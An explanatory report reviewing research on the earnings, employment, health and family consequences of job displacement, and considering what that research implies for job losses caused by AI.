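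People who keep their next job may be more capable or luckier than those who lose it, so comparing the two groups may exaggerate the damage from repeated job loss. Stevens found that repeated losses were not concentrated in any identifiable group. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because employers may notice differences between workers that a survey does not record.

Jarosch found the same pattern in German records. He studied people who had held a job for at least three years and then went onto unemployment benefits. In the following year, their risk of losing a job was more than 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and it never quite returned to normal. Over 20 years, they lost 21.3 percent of the present value of their expected earnings. Lower employment accounted for roughly 45 percent of this loss, a much larger share than in Washington.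 His sample excludes everyone who went straight into another job, so it overrepresents the harder cases. Losses also varied widely, and the median worker's earnings had fully recovered after 15 years.

To explain these losses, Jarosch built a model in which jobs differ in security as well as productivity. People start in insecure jobs and gradually move to safer, better-paid ones. A worker who loses a safe job has to start again in an insecure one, where another layoff is more likely. Workers can also lose skills while out of work. When Jarosch made every job equally secure, employment and wages recovered quickly. When he held skills fixed, employment stayed low but wages recovered much faster than they do in the data. The model produced a lasting wage loss only when jobs differed in security and skills could change, because repeated spells without work kept workers from accumulating experience.

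A simulation like this shows only that job insecurity could cause losses of the observed size. Jarosch also has direct evidence that German employers differ persistently in how often their workers become unemployed, and these differences are even larger than the model requires. The evidence that workers gradually move to safer employers is weaker, because the average move from one job to another reduced the risk of unemployment by only a little over 2 percent.

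The German studies differ somewhat on why wages stay low. Schmieder and colleagues attribute most of the wage loss to employer premiums. In Jarosch's model, losing the employer and losing skills contribute about equally, and skills matter more as time passes. Schmieder's result is the safer guide to wages because it comes from measured pay at each employer, while Jarosch's depends on how the model treats skills. Jarosch's study is more helpful for explaining why employment stays low.

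### If AI removes the job

Applying these findings to AI takes some inference. It is worth trying mainly because the same loss of pay can have different implications for the economy and call for different help.

Suppose a bank pays its back-office staff $5 an hour more than they could earn elsewhere, then replaces them with software. If the workers soon find jobs in which they are just as productive, each loses $5 an hour, which goes instead to the bank's owners, its customers or the software supplier. The economist Robert Hall made this point about layoffs in general, calling such a loss private rather than social. The harm to the workers is just as real, but it would be a mistake to count it as a loss to the economy as a whole.

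Schmieder and colleagues note that employers that pay high premiums also tend to have high output per worker, so a worker who moves to a low-premium employer may produce less as well as earn less. They also caution that some premiums may compensate for unpleasant working conditions, in which case the worker's overall loss is smaller than the pay cut.

Lost matches and lost skills can affect the economy differently. When a factory closes and a machinist's knowledge of its equipment becomes useless, the economy loses what that knowledge could have produced. Lachowska and colleagues conclude from the importance of matches that a large part of displaced workers' losses is probably a loss to society. This conclusion may not apply to AI. If software now does the work that required the insurance clerk's knowledge, employers no longer pay for that knowledge, but customers still get their claims processed.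 She is no better off than the machinist, but the economy may lose less. It still loses something if she ends up in a job that wastes the abilities she still has.

AI could also make occupation-specific skills matter more than they have in past layoffs. Some people in Jarosch's data returned to their old industry and occupation because those jobs still existed, but they may not if AI removes them everywhere at once. Braxton and Taska studied a related problem, in which technology changes the skills employers require.

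The right remedy depends on why earnings stay low. Retraining may help someone whose skills have lost their value, if employers in another occupation need the new ones. It does little for someone whose skills are still valuable but whose old employer paid more than others do. That person needs access to other high-paying employers, or money to cover part of the lost pay. Someone who has lost a job that suited them well may gain most from time and information to search for another, and pressure to accept the first offer could make things worse.

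The first job a displaced worker is offered may also be insecure, and AI could increase that risk. A customer-support worker replaced by a chatbot might quickly find similar work at a company that does not yet use one. Her skills would transfer and she might lose little pay at first, but she could be laid off again for the same reason once her new employer adopted a chatbot.

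## Does long unemployment itself erode skills and job prospects?

Some displaced workers go many months without finding even an insecure job, and the longer people have been unemployed, the less likely they are to find work soon. Between 2008 and 2014, about 25 percent of newly unemployed Americans found a job each month, compared with about 10 percent of those who had been unemployed for a year (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2015, *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed*).

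The time without work may have caused this decline by lowering each person's chances, an effect economists call duration dependence. Skills may fade, employers may distrust a long gap on a résumé, and people may lose heart and apply for fewer jobs. The other explanation is selection. People who find work easily leave unemployment early, so those still looking after a year may be mostly people who had poor chances from the start.

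Getting people back to work quickly prevents some of the harm if unemployment itself erodes their skills and job prospects. If instead the people who stay unemployed longest are those who would have struggled anyway, speed matters less and identifying those people matters more.

### How selection lowers the average

Suppose 100 people lose their jobs on the same day. Fifty of them have a 50 percent chance of finding work in each month they are still looking, and the other fifty have a 10 percent chance. These chances never change.

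| Month | Still looking, 50% chance | Still looking, 10% chance | Find work that month | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 17 | 24% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 10.3 | 19% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 15.7 | 1.6 | 10% |

The average job-finding rate falls by two-thirds within a year, even though no individual's chance of finding work has changed. That decline is at least as steep as the one in the American data.

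Now suppose that all 100 people are identical, and that each person's chance of finding a job drops from 30 percent to 24 and then 19 percent because employers lose interest. The last two columns of the table would be the same. *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo, 2013) cites a 1984 proof by Heckman and Singer that job-finding records with only one spell of unemployment per person cannot separate the two explanations unless the researcher makes further assumptions about how people's chances behave.

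Selection can also cause duration dependence. In the sixth month, about 95 percent of the people still looking come from the group with poor chances. An employer who knows this and thinks poor chances reflect poor work will hesitate to hire anyone who has been unemployed for six months. The few strong candidates who have been unlucky will then find it harder to get a job because they have been out of work so long, even if their skills are intact.

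### Experiments with fictitious applications

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by sending fictitious résumés to real job advertisements. They randomly vary the time since the applicant's last job and count how many employers call back. Because the applicants are fictitious, any fall in callbacks for longer gaps must come from what employers think a gap means, not from an actual loss of skills.

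Two large American experiments of this kind reached opposite results.

| | Kroft and colleagues | Farber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 2011 to July 2012 | March 2012 to August 2014 |
| Applications | 12,054, to 3,040 jobs | 12,224, to 4,594 jobs |
| Places | 100 largest metropolitan areas | Eight cities |
| Jobs | Clerical, customer service, sales | Office support |
| Applicants | Men and women, average age 27, mixed education | Women aged 35 to 58, all with four-year degrees |
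| Time unemployed | 1 to 36 months | 0 to 52 weeks |
| Callbacks | About 7% at one month, 4% at eight months, then flat | 10.1% at 0 weeks, 10.0% at 52 weeks |

Kroft and colleagues found a large drop in callbacks, about 45 percent over eight months of unemployment. For comparison, they cite a well-known experiment in which résumés with names common among Black Americans got about 33 percent fewer callbacks than otherwise similar résumés. Newly unemployed applicants got more callbacks than applicants who still had a job, so being out of work was not a disadvantage in itself.

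The drop was also much steeper in cities where jobs were plentiful. By the study's estimates, it almost disappeared in a city whose unemployment rate was about 2.5 percentage points above average. This fits the idea that employers treat a gap as a clue about the applicant. Where jobs are scarce, many capable people are out of work for a long time, so employers can learn little about an applicant from a gap. If employers were only allowing for skills that fade at a steady rate, the drop should have been about the same everywhere. Applicants in cities with high unemployment were still worse off, because employers there called back fewer people overall.

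Farber and colleagues found no effect of unemployment in strong or weak job markets, but the employers in their experiment did respond to applicants' age and current job. Applicants aged 55 to 58 got callbacks 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 12 percent for those in their thirties and early forties. Résumés that listed a low-level job the applicant had just started, such as supermarket cashier or restaurant server, got callbacks 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent for the rest. Farber and colleagues suggest that some employers, or their application-sorting software, reject people whose latest job looks irrelevant. They advise applicants who take such a job to leave it off their résumé.

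Farber and colleagues reanalysed the data from Kroft and colleagues to find out why the two experiments disagree. The earlier experiment had counted only interview requests, while theirs counted every callback, but counting every callback in the earlier data made the effect of unemployment even stronger. The effect also remained when they kept only applicants with four-year degrees, or only the cities that both experiments covered. The later dates of their own experiment don't explain the difference well either, because the job market was improving, which should have strengthened the effect.

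Farber and colleagues think age is the most likely reason their results differ from those of the earlier experiment. Almost all the applicants in that experiment were between 21 and 33, with about five years of work experience on average. An employer reading about someone with 20 years of steady office work has much more evidence to judge them by, and may care less about a recent gap. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. In the earlier data, the effect of long unemployment did not shrink steadily with age. Farber and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nunley and co-authors that found no effect for recent American college graduates, even though they had short work histories. In Sweden, Eriksson and Rooth found that long unemployment reduced callbacks for jobs requiring little or moderate skill, but not for jobs requiring a university degree.

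Together, the experiments show that employers sometimes penalise long unemployment, most clearly when applicants are young and the jobs don't require a degree. The long-tenured workers in displacement research are more like the applicants in the later experiment, so a résumé gap may hurt them less than their age does.

A 45 percent fall in callbacks also need not mean an equal fall in the chance of finding work. Not every callback leads to a job offer, and people find jobs through former colleagues as well as advertisements. They can also respond to a lower callback rate by applying more often.

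### What job seekers expect

Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, addressed the problem using unemployed people's own estimates of their chances of finding work. Job seekers may know things that ordinary records leave out, such as how many former colleagues might help or how badly their last interviews went. If people who expect to find work soon do find it sooner, their answers reveal some of these differences.

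The answers did predict who found work. Using them, Mueller and colleagues estimate that people's chances of finding work differ widely, and that selection explains most of the decline in job finding as unemployment lengthens. There may still be some duration dependence, but the estimates suggest that most people still unemployed after a year were likely to struggle to find work from the start.

Job seekers did not lower their expectations as their unemployment went on. They were too optimistic on average, especially the long-term unemployed. This can prolong unemployment, for example if someone turns down an acceptable offer believing a better one will come soon. In a simulation, Mueller and colleagues found that such mistaken beliefs could account for more than 10 percent of long-term unemployment.

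### Do unused skills fade?

Few studies measure skills directly. Edin and Gustavsson (2005), in *Time out of work and skill depreciation*, used results from 622 Swedes who took a literacy test in 1994 and an equivalent one in 1998. The tests covered practical tasks, such as understanding a medicine label or using numbers in a printed document. Seventy-three of the participants were out of work when they took the second test.

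Literacy scores fell further for people who had been out of work, and fell more the longer they were out. A year without work moved someone from the middle of the distribution to between the 44th and 45th percentile. The implied loss of pay was small, between 0.5 and 1 percent for each year out. Edin and Gustavsson compare this with an earlier estimate that a year out of work reduces wages by about 3.2 percent, and calculate that fading literacy skills would explain 16 to 29 percent of that reduction.

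The direction of causation is uncertain. People whose skills were already declining may have been more likely to lose their jobs, and Edin and Gustavsson could not rule this out with only two tests. About one in ten of those out of work had a long-term illness, which could lower their scores and keep them from working. The test measures general abilities that people use in daily life, so skills specific to an occupation might fade faster.

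*Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020) provides a much better test, using a waiting list for teaching jobs in Greece. Until 2011, anyone with an education degree was entitled to a public teaching post, but had to wait for one, often for years. Places on the list depended on the exact date of the degree. Within a given month, that date depended largely on chance, such as when an oral exam took place or how quickly the university processed a grade. Two equally good teachers could therefore wait very different lengths of time. Because posts went to people in list order, no employer could reject a teacher for having waited too long.

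The researchers measured teachers' skill by their students' exam results. An extra year without formal work lowered students' scores by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 48th percentile. It also made students 1.8 percentage points less likely to get into university. As a check, the researchers looked at teachers of subjects outside the national exams. Those teachers' waiting times were unrelated to students' scores in the exam subjects, as one would expect if the waiting itself caused the effect.

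A teacher who waits a year can fall behind in two ways. She may forget things, and she misses what she would have learned in the classroom. Dinerstein and colleagues separate these with a simple model:

skill next year = skill this year × (1 − δ + γ) if she teaches

skill next year = skill this year × (1 − δ) if she does not

Here δ is the depreciation rate, the share of skill that fades each year, and γ is the gain from a year's experience. For teachers early in their careers, they estimate that δ is 4.3 percent and γ is 6.8 percent. A teacher who works therefore improves by 2.5 percent a year, while one who waits gets 4.3 percent worse. After three years, the one who waited would be about 19 percent behind. These percentages are on a scale based on students' exam scores, so they do not translate directly into pay cuts.

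Unlike displaced workers, many of the Greek teachers were waiting for their first teaching job. In a survey of 200 current and former teachers, 54 percent said they had given private lessons while waiting, which probably preserved some of their skills. The study is still good evidence that time away from an occupation can make people worse at it, even when no employer penalizes them for the gap.

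### The effect on the next wage

People who take longer to find a new job usually earn less in it, but they may have been weaker candidates anyway. To measure how much the delay itself lowers pay, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Unemployment Duration on Wages*, used German rules from the 1980s under which the maximum length of unemployment benefits jumped at certain birthdays. People who claimed just after such a birthday could draw benefits for longer than those who claimed just before it, and on average they stayed out of work longer. The two groups were otherwise alike, so selection cannot explain a difference in their later wages.

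Schmieder and colleagues compared people who had been out of work for the same number of months but were entitled to benefits for different lengths of time. Their wages were the same, so longer benefits did not seem to affect wages by making people choosier about offers. The lower average wage of the group with longer benefits must therefore have come from the extra time out of work.

They estimate that each additional month out of work reduced the daily wage in the next job by about 0.8 percent. Comparing people with short and long spells would have given an effect one and a half to two times as large, which suggests that part of the gap exists because people with long spells would have earned less anyway. The remaining wage loss could come from fading skills, employers' suspicions or a move into a different kind of job.

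If the insurance clerk, who found a job at $24 an hour, had taken six months longer to find one, she would have earned about $22.85 an hour by the German estimate. Schmieder and colleagues also found that the effect faded after a few years in a job and was statistically indistinguishable from zero after five.

Long unemployment is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lasting wage losses after displacement, which in Germany were still present after ten years. The loss of a higher-paying employer or a well-matched job explains them better.

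However, the 0.8 percent figure covers only people who eventually found work, and those who gave up looking lost all the pay they would have earned. The figure also comes from middle-aged Germans in the 1980s, and Schmieder and colleagues found signs that the effect was larger in recessions.

### When the job changes and the worker forgets nothing

Dinerstein and colleagues describe the skill loss among Greek teachers as depreciation, not obsolescence, because the curriculum and technology in schools did not change during the period. AI could instead make skills obsolete. For example, software could take over the insurance clerk's claims work even though she still remembers every rule.

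That loss is as large on her first day out of work as a year later, and it also threatens colleagues who still have their jobs. A literacy test would not detect it. Finding her another job quickly would keep her general skills in use but not restore the value of what she knows about claims.

Time out of work could still put her further behind if the occupation survives in a new form. Suppose clerks now check the software's decisions and handle the cases it gets wrong. Those who kept their jobs would learn this work while she was away. In the Greek model's terms, δ could be zero while γ is unusually high. If each year of this experience made a clerk 15 percent better at the new job (an invented figure), someone who had forgotten nothing would be 13 percent behind after one year away and 34 percent behind after three.

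How employers would treat a long gap is harder to predict. In the experiment by Kroft and colleagues, employers were more forgiving of long gaps in weak job markets, and they may be similarly forgiving when they know that the same software displaced many capable people. But they may also assume that someone who has been away for a year has never used the new tools. A clerk who works in a supermarket in the meantime could also face the penalty that Farber and colleagues found for low-level jobs.

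Selection will make this difficult to measure. After layoffs caused by AI, people whose skills are still in demand will tend to find work first, while those whose skills have lost their value remain unemployed. The average job-finding rate would then fall over time, as it did among the 100 people in the example, even if unemployment itself did no harm. Researchers could easily blame time out of work for a loss that happened when the job disappeared.

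## What does losing a job do to health and to families?

The Pennsylvania men who lost long-held jobs in the early 1980s earned less for years afterwards and had a higher risk of death. Later studies mostly find that displacement raises men's risk of death, though usually by less than in Pennsylvania. The wives of displaced men can be affected too, but the evidence on displaced women is mixed. Yet fewer people die overall during recessions, even though many workers lose their jobs.

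### Deaths among displaced men in Pennsylvania

In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania's earnings records to Social Security death records for the whole United States up to 2006. They could therefore count deaths among men who had left the state and no longer appeared in its earnings data.

The sample was 21,573 men who met the same conditions on age, job tenure and firm size as the workers in the Pennsylvania earnings study. Of these, 7,256 left their firms during mass layoffs between 1980 and 1986. Too few women had held such stable jobs to give reliable results.

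A man who died while his firm was making cuts would drop off the payroll and look like a displaced worker. To avoid this error, Sullivan and von Wachter excluded everyone who died in the year of their firm's mass layoff. They then estimated the equation

log(pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)) = xᵢβ + δDᵢₜ + age effect + year effect

where pᵢₜ is the chance that man i dies in year t if he was alive the year before, xᵢ describes his earnings in the 1970s, and Dᵢₜ equals 1 if he has already been displaced. Because few men of this age die in any one year, δ is close to the proportional increase in the death rate. Over the whole period to 2006 it was about 0.17, or 17 percent.

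In the year after displacement, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later, they were still 10 to 15 percent higher. Men under 55 had larger proportional increases than older men, and men displaced after 60 had almost no lasting increase. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that older workers had better access to pensions, Social Security and public health insurance, and fewer years of earnings left to lose.

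All these percentages describe relative risk, which is the displaced men's death rate compared with that of similar men. Absolute risk, the share of people who die, can move differently, as the raw death rates in the sample show.

| Deaths per 1,000 men per year | Displaced | Not displaced | Relative increase | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | 5.15 | 3.67 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 2000–06 | 11.91 | 10.27 | 16% | 1.6 |

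The relative increase fell by more than half between the two periods, but the number of extra deaths hardly changed because deaths had become more common among all the men as they aged. Even with the 40 percent increase in the first period, about 995 of every 1,000 displaced men survived each year, compared with about 996 of the others.

Sullivan and von Wachter estimated the years of life lost by adding up a man's chances of still being alive at each later age, with and without the extra risk. For a man displaced at 40, the difference was 1.0 to 1.5 years. But a man who was 40 in 1983 was only 63 when the death records ended, so they assumed that the proportional increase in the odds of dying at the oldest ages they observed would continue for the rest of his life. This is plausible because the increase was stable at older ages. They also report that the extrapolated years were not the main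 source of the result. The loss would be smaller if the increase eventually disappeared.

Among the men who kept their jobs, the death rate rose by about 8 percent with each year of age. A man whose risk of dying is 10 to 15 percent above normal therefore has roughly the same risk as a man one to two years older.

Managers might have laid off men who were already in poor health, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared all the men at the shrinking firms with men at stable firms. About three in ten men at the shrinking firms lost their jobs because of the cuts. After adjusting for that share, the increase in deaths was about as large as in the main results, so earlier poor health probably does not explain those results. However, Pennsylvania was in a severe slump at the time, and they accept that their figures may overstate the average effect elsewhere.

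Lower pay may account for much of the lasting increase in death rates. Displacement reduced long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent in these data. Men who had earned 10 percent less in the 1970s had death rates about 5 percent higher, so the earnings lost to displacement would predict death rates 7.5 to 10 percent higher, or half to three-quarters of the lasting increase. Less stable earnings could explain roughly another fifth. When Sullivan and von Wachter adjusted for the change in each man's earnings, displacement no longer predicted deaths.

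The researchers do not conclude that the lost pay caused the deaths. Depression after a layoff, for example, could both lower a man's earnings and shorten his life. The records also lacked information on health insurance, which many Americans get through their employers.

### Thirty years of Finnish records

Finland went through a depression in the early 1990s, partly because its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed. So many firms closed or cut staff that the people who lost their jobs were fairly ordinary workers. Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024) studied deaths after job displacement, using national registers to follow 590,823 private-sector employees until the end of 2020. These employees were aged 25 to 55 and had worked continuously for at least two years. Between 1990 and 1994, 114,257 of them lost their jobs when their workplace closed or cut at least half its staff.

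Zellers and colleagues compared the death rates of displaced and other workers of the same age in Finland, adjusting for sex, education, marriage and children. Displaced workers' death rates were 17 percent higher from 1990 to 2000, 14 percent higher from 1990 to 2005, 12 percent higher from 1990 to 2010 and 9 percent higher from 1990 to 2020. The last figure includes the larger increases of the earlier years, so the increase in the final decade alone must have been below 9 percent. The effect lasted a long time, but it was smaller than in Pennsylvania, especially at first.

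Among displaced workers, deaths from suicide, alcohol, accidents and violence were higher from the earliest period. Deaths from cancer and heart disease were higher only in the longer follow-ups, as one would expect of diseases that develop slowly. Over the full period, displaced workers were 21 percent more likely to die of lung cancer, and the increase was the same for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes. Zellers and colleagues therefore suggest further research on whether people smoke more after losing a job.

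As a check, the researchers looked at causes of death that they did not expect job loss to affect. Deaths from dementia and hormonal disorders were no higher among displaced workers. This makes it less likely that these workers were already less healthy in every way, but the study had no direct measure of their health before they lost their jobs.

The risk rose most for people who lost their jobs in 1990 or 1991 and did not rise for those who lost them in 1994. The earlier group had to look for work while unemployment was still rising, which may be why they fared worse, although the study did not test this.

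### Spouses and children

Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2025), in *In Sickness and in Health*, studied the same Finnish depression but linked the records of partners who lived together. For every 100,000 men who lost their jobs, they found 1,100 additional deaths, about 660 among the men and 440 among their partners. They found no such increase for either partner when a woman lost her job.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2022) report that the extra deaths occurred over 20 years, with only about a fifth in the first five years. The men had all lost their jobs in plant closures. Before the closures, they had been admitted to hospital about as often as other workers. More than 6 percent of the sample died within 20 years, so 660 extra deaths per 100,000 men is a relative increase of roughly a tenth, close to the figures from Zellers and colleagues.

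Couples did little to make up the lost income. Ten years after a man lost his job, his partner was only about 1 percent more likely to be working, and partners' earnings rose by at most 3 percent in the long run. The fall in the couple's income accounted for up to a quarter of the extra deaths among the men. The men's deaths did not seem to explain the harm to their partners, even though widowed people often die sooner. Women with dependent children at home had no increase in risk, for unclear reasons.

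The results for women are harder to interpret. Displaced men lost more money than displaced women, but this does not fully explain the difference between them, since Gathmann and colleagues still found no effect among women whose education and careers resembled those of men. Zellers and colleagues also found a smaller effect for women than for men. Losing a job may have hurt men's status and identity more than women's in Finland in the 1990s, in which case the result might not hold for women elsewhere or today.

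Children may be affected too, but studies disagree about how much. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) compared Canadian children whose fathers lost jobs in firm closures in the early 1980s with children whose fathers had earned similar amounts but kept their jobs. As adults, the children of displaced fathers earned about 9 percent less, and the difference was mainly among those from poorer families.

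Hilger (2016), in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*, found much smaller effects in American tax records covering about 7 million layoffs of fathers. He compared children whose fathers were laid off before the children reached college age with children whose fathers were laid off later. All the fathers were laid off at some point, which removes many differences between the families. Family income fell sharply, but the children's college attendance and early earnings fell only slightly. Hilger's comparison is probably the better guide to teenagers' education in the United States. It is less informative about younger children, or about poor families, where the Canadian losses were concentrated.

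### Does poor health come before the layoff?

Some studies can't rule out that people lost their jobs because they were already unwell. In April 2026, the *American Journal of Public Health* published a study of more than 7,200 American workers. It linked one layoff to a 23 percent higher risk of dying before 65, and two or more to a risk about 30 percent higher, according to *Layoffs, up 50% in U.S., linked to higher risk of early death* in Public Health Watch.

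In *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, a conference abstract with matching figures, Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025) counted how many of each person's jobs ended in a layoff between 1979 and 2012, then recorded deaths over the next ten years. There were about 19 extra deaths a year for every 10,000 people with one layoff, and about 33 for those with two or more. The estimates are imprecise. For people with two or more layoffs, the risk of death could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percent lower to 77 percent higher.

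This research is observational. The researchers compared people with different histories but had no closure or other outside event to separate the effects of job loss from the effects of whatever caused it. Someone who drinks heavily or has a chronic illness may be more likely both to lose several jobs and to die early, and statistical adjustments can remove only measured differences. The design also misses anyone who died before 2012, including those who died soon after an early layoff. The research supports the other evidence but would not be convincing alone.

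*The Effect of Job Loss on Health* (Michaud, Crimmins and Hurd, 2016) used biomarkers, which are physical measurements such as blood sugar, from a survey of older Americans. People who had been laid off had worse biomarkers than other people, but those who had lost their jobs in a business closure did not. This is a reason for caution about blaming job loss itself for poor health, because closures should then do damage as well.

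If employers chose to lay off less healthy people, that would explain why health suffered after layoffs but not after closures. But Michaud and colleagues still found strong effects of layoffs when they matched people on their earlier health and on how likely they had thought they were to lose their jobs. A layoff may also do more harm than a closure because other employers may see it as a sign of low ability, and because a person whom the firm chose to let go may take it harder than someone whose whole workplace closed. The survey's participants were older, which could also explain the lack of harm after closures, since Sullivan and von Wachter found little lasting effect on men displaced near retirement. In Finland, closures raised men's mortality, so the American result does not show that closures are harmless.

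In a Dutch study, *The Short-Run Effects of Unexpected Job Loss on Health*, Been, Suari-Andreu and Knoef (2026) found no immediate decline in physical or mental health, even though people had not expected to lose their jobs. Headaches and fatigue became less common, and they suggest that relief from stress at work outweighed new worries about money. This seems to conflict with the Pennsylvania result, where the risk of death was highest soon after the layoff. However, everyday symptoms can improve on average while there are a few extra deaths among people who cope badly, and a study of immediate effects cannot detect diseases that take decades to develop.

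### Why fewer people can die in a recession

Studies of whole populations often find that death rates fall when unemployment rises, even if losing a job raises a person's own risk of death. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Profili (2026), in *The Impact of the Great Recession on Mortality*, estimate that the recession that began in 2007 lowered the average age-adjusted American death rate by about 2 percent for at least ten years.

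This figure covers everyone, including retired people and workers who kept their jobs. Displaced workers are a small group with low death rates to begin with, so even a large relative increase among them adds few deaths to the total. The invented example below shows how a 2 percent fall could occur in a town of 100,000 adults even if the death rate among displaced workers doubled.

| | People | Deaths in a normal year | Deaths in a recession year |
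|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 3,000 | 12 | 24 |
| Everyone else | 97,000 | 988 | 956 |
| Whole town | 100,000 | 1,000 | 980 |

The recession causes 12 extra deaths among displaced workers and prevents 32 among other people. The two results are consistent, but anyone who looked only at the town's total, which falls by 20 deaths, would miss the harm to displaced workers.

Other people may benefit because a slower economy brings less traffic, fewer accidents at work and less pollution. Those who work shorter hours may also have more time to exercise or see a doctor. Sullivan and von Wachter note that the displaced men in their study did not get this benefit in the long run, because most went back to work for less pay. They also suggest that recessions lower deaths immediately, while most of the harm to displaced workers comes years later. The new estimate weakens this explanation because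 it shows lower mortality for at least a decade.

Economic shocks can raise or lower mortality. In *Great Recessions, Killer Trade Deals* (2026), Finkelstein reports that deaths rose in American areas more exposed to competition from Mexico after the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement. She attributes the difference to the kinds of jobs lost, since losing manufacturing jobs raised an area's mortality and losing other jobs lowered it.

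It would be risky to conclude from this finding that AI-driven job losses outside manufacturing are harmless or even good for health. The finding covers everyone in an area and does not show that displaced office workers live longer. The health benefits may also not appear. If AI lets firms produce more with fewer people, jobs could disappear without the fall in traffic and pollution that accompanies a recession.

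### Deaths among workers in declining occupations

The closest evidence on technological change comes from Sweden. Hernnäs (2026), in *Mortality, morbidity, and occupational decline*, asked whether people in occupations that later shrank were more likely to die early, whether or not they lost a job. The study does not separate declines caused by technology from those caused by imports or the movement of work abroad.

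The main sample in Hernnäs's 2024 working paper was 875,101 people who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. She recorded deaths through 2015, when the oldest were about 66. She counted an occupation as declining if its employment fell by more than 25 percent. She compared people of the same age, sex and education who had earned similar amounts, and adjusted for how dangerous each occupation had been in earlier decades. She also adjusted for U.S. government forecasts of which occupations would shrink, so that the results would reflect declines workers could not easily have foreseen.

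Sweden changed its list of occupations in the 1990s, partly because some had declined, which makes Swedish declines hard to measure. Hernnäs therefore used what happened to the same occupations in the United States. The calculation has two steps:

1. About 5.8 percent of the sample died. The share was 0.32 percentage points higher among people in occupations that declined in the United States, a relative increase of about 6 percent.
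2. Some of those occupations did not decline in Sweden. Working in one raised the chance that a person's Swedish occupation declined by only 30 percentage points. Dividing 0.32 by 0.30 gives about 1.1 percentage points, or nearly a fifth of the average death rate. This estimates the effect on people whose occupation declined in both countries.

The published article gives a range of 6 to 19 percent. In absolute terms, that is about 3 to 11 extra deaths per 1,000 people over 30 years.

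The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation suffered most. Decline in both countries raised their risk of death by about 2 percentage points, more than twice the increase for the middle third. Hernnäs found little effect on people older than 36 in 1985, perhaps because many retired before most of the decline.

Men in declining occupations had more deaths from heart and circulatory disease, although this estimate is borderline significant. Women in these occupations had more deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide. Such deaths are rare, at about 5 per 1,000 women in the sample, but women in occupations that declined in the United States had about 2 more per 1,000. In Finland, Gathmann and colleagues found no increase in mortality among displaced women, and Zellers and colleagues found a smaller increase among women than among men. A forecast should not assume that AI-driven job loss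 will leave women's health unharmed, particularly since the Pennsylvania study could not examine women.

The increase in deaths looks large relative to the lost pay. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) puts that loss at no more than 2 to 5 percent of earnings over 28 years. In Pennsylvania, 10 percent lower earnings went with about 5 percent more deaths. At that ratio, the Swedish losses would correspond to an increase of only 1 to 2.5 percent, while Hernnäs's comparable figure is 6 percent. Losing status, or work that people identified with, may have caused some of the extra deaths. But the margin of error on the 6 percent runs from about 1 to 10 percent, so lost pay could still explain most of the increase.

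Most studies of job loss would miss much of this harm, because some of the Swedes kept their jobs as their occupation shrank and others moved to different work without being laid off. If AI shrinks occupations mainly by reducing hiring, the people already in them could suffer in similar ways without being counted as displaced workers.

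## Is it worse to lose a job to technology than for other reasons?

Hernnäs found a higher risk of early death among the Swedes whose occupations shrank, but on average these workers lost only a small share of their career earnings. Displaced workers lose much more, and they seem to lose the most when technology has been changing their occupation. In several estimates, the losses of this last group are 65 to 100 percent larger than those of other displaced workers.

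Most of these studies do not show why each person lost a job. Researchers measure how much technology changed or shrank an occupation, then look at people who lost jobs in that occupation for any reason. An insurance clerk whose employer went bankrupt counts the same as one whose employer replaced her with software.

### Rising requirements in job advertisements

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They estimate that displaced workers' earnings would have fallen about 45 percent less if the technology in their occupations had not changed. The figure does not measure the share of job losses caused by technology.

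Braxton and Taska (2022) measured technological change with a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. For each occupation, they calculated the change between 2007 and 2017 in the share of advertisements that listed a computer or software skill. If the share for insurance clerks had risen from 30 to 50 percent, for example, the occupation's technological change would be 20 percentage points. In their *Online Appendix*, they report increases in every broad group of occupations, with large increases in engineering and business and small ones in transport and food service.

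They then matched this measure to people in the Displaced Worker Survey. For 6,742 people aged 25 to 65 who had found new jobs, they estimated

change in log earnings = α + β × technological change in the old occupation + controls + error

The controls included age, education and time in the lost job. Workers from an occupation where technological change was one standard deviation above average ended up earning about 3.4 percent less than similar workers from an average occupation (β = −0.0345). The estimate was nearly the same for men and women, for workers above and below 45, and for people with more and less education.

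The survey cannot show what would have happened without any technological change. To estimate that, Braxton and Taska simulated the labour market and adjusted the simulation to resemble American data on pay, unemployment and moves between occupations. Displaced workers in the simulation lost 7.63 percent of their earnings. When technology stopped advancing, they lost 4.16 percent, a loss about 45 percent smaller. When experience in a particular occupation also had no value, the loss fell to 1.53 percent.

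Earnings records show a similar result without the simulation. Braxton and Taska followed 8,000 people who had spent time on layoff between 2007 and 2015, a broader group than displaced workers. They estimated that the present value of lost earnings over the first five years was about $40,900 for someone from an occupation with average technological change and $24,700, or about 40 percent less, for someone from an occupation with none. But few occupations had no technological change, so the lower figure depends on the assumption that losses rise in a straight line with such change.

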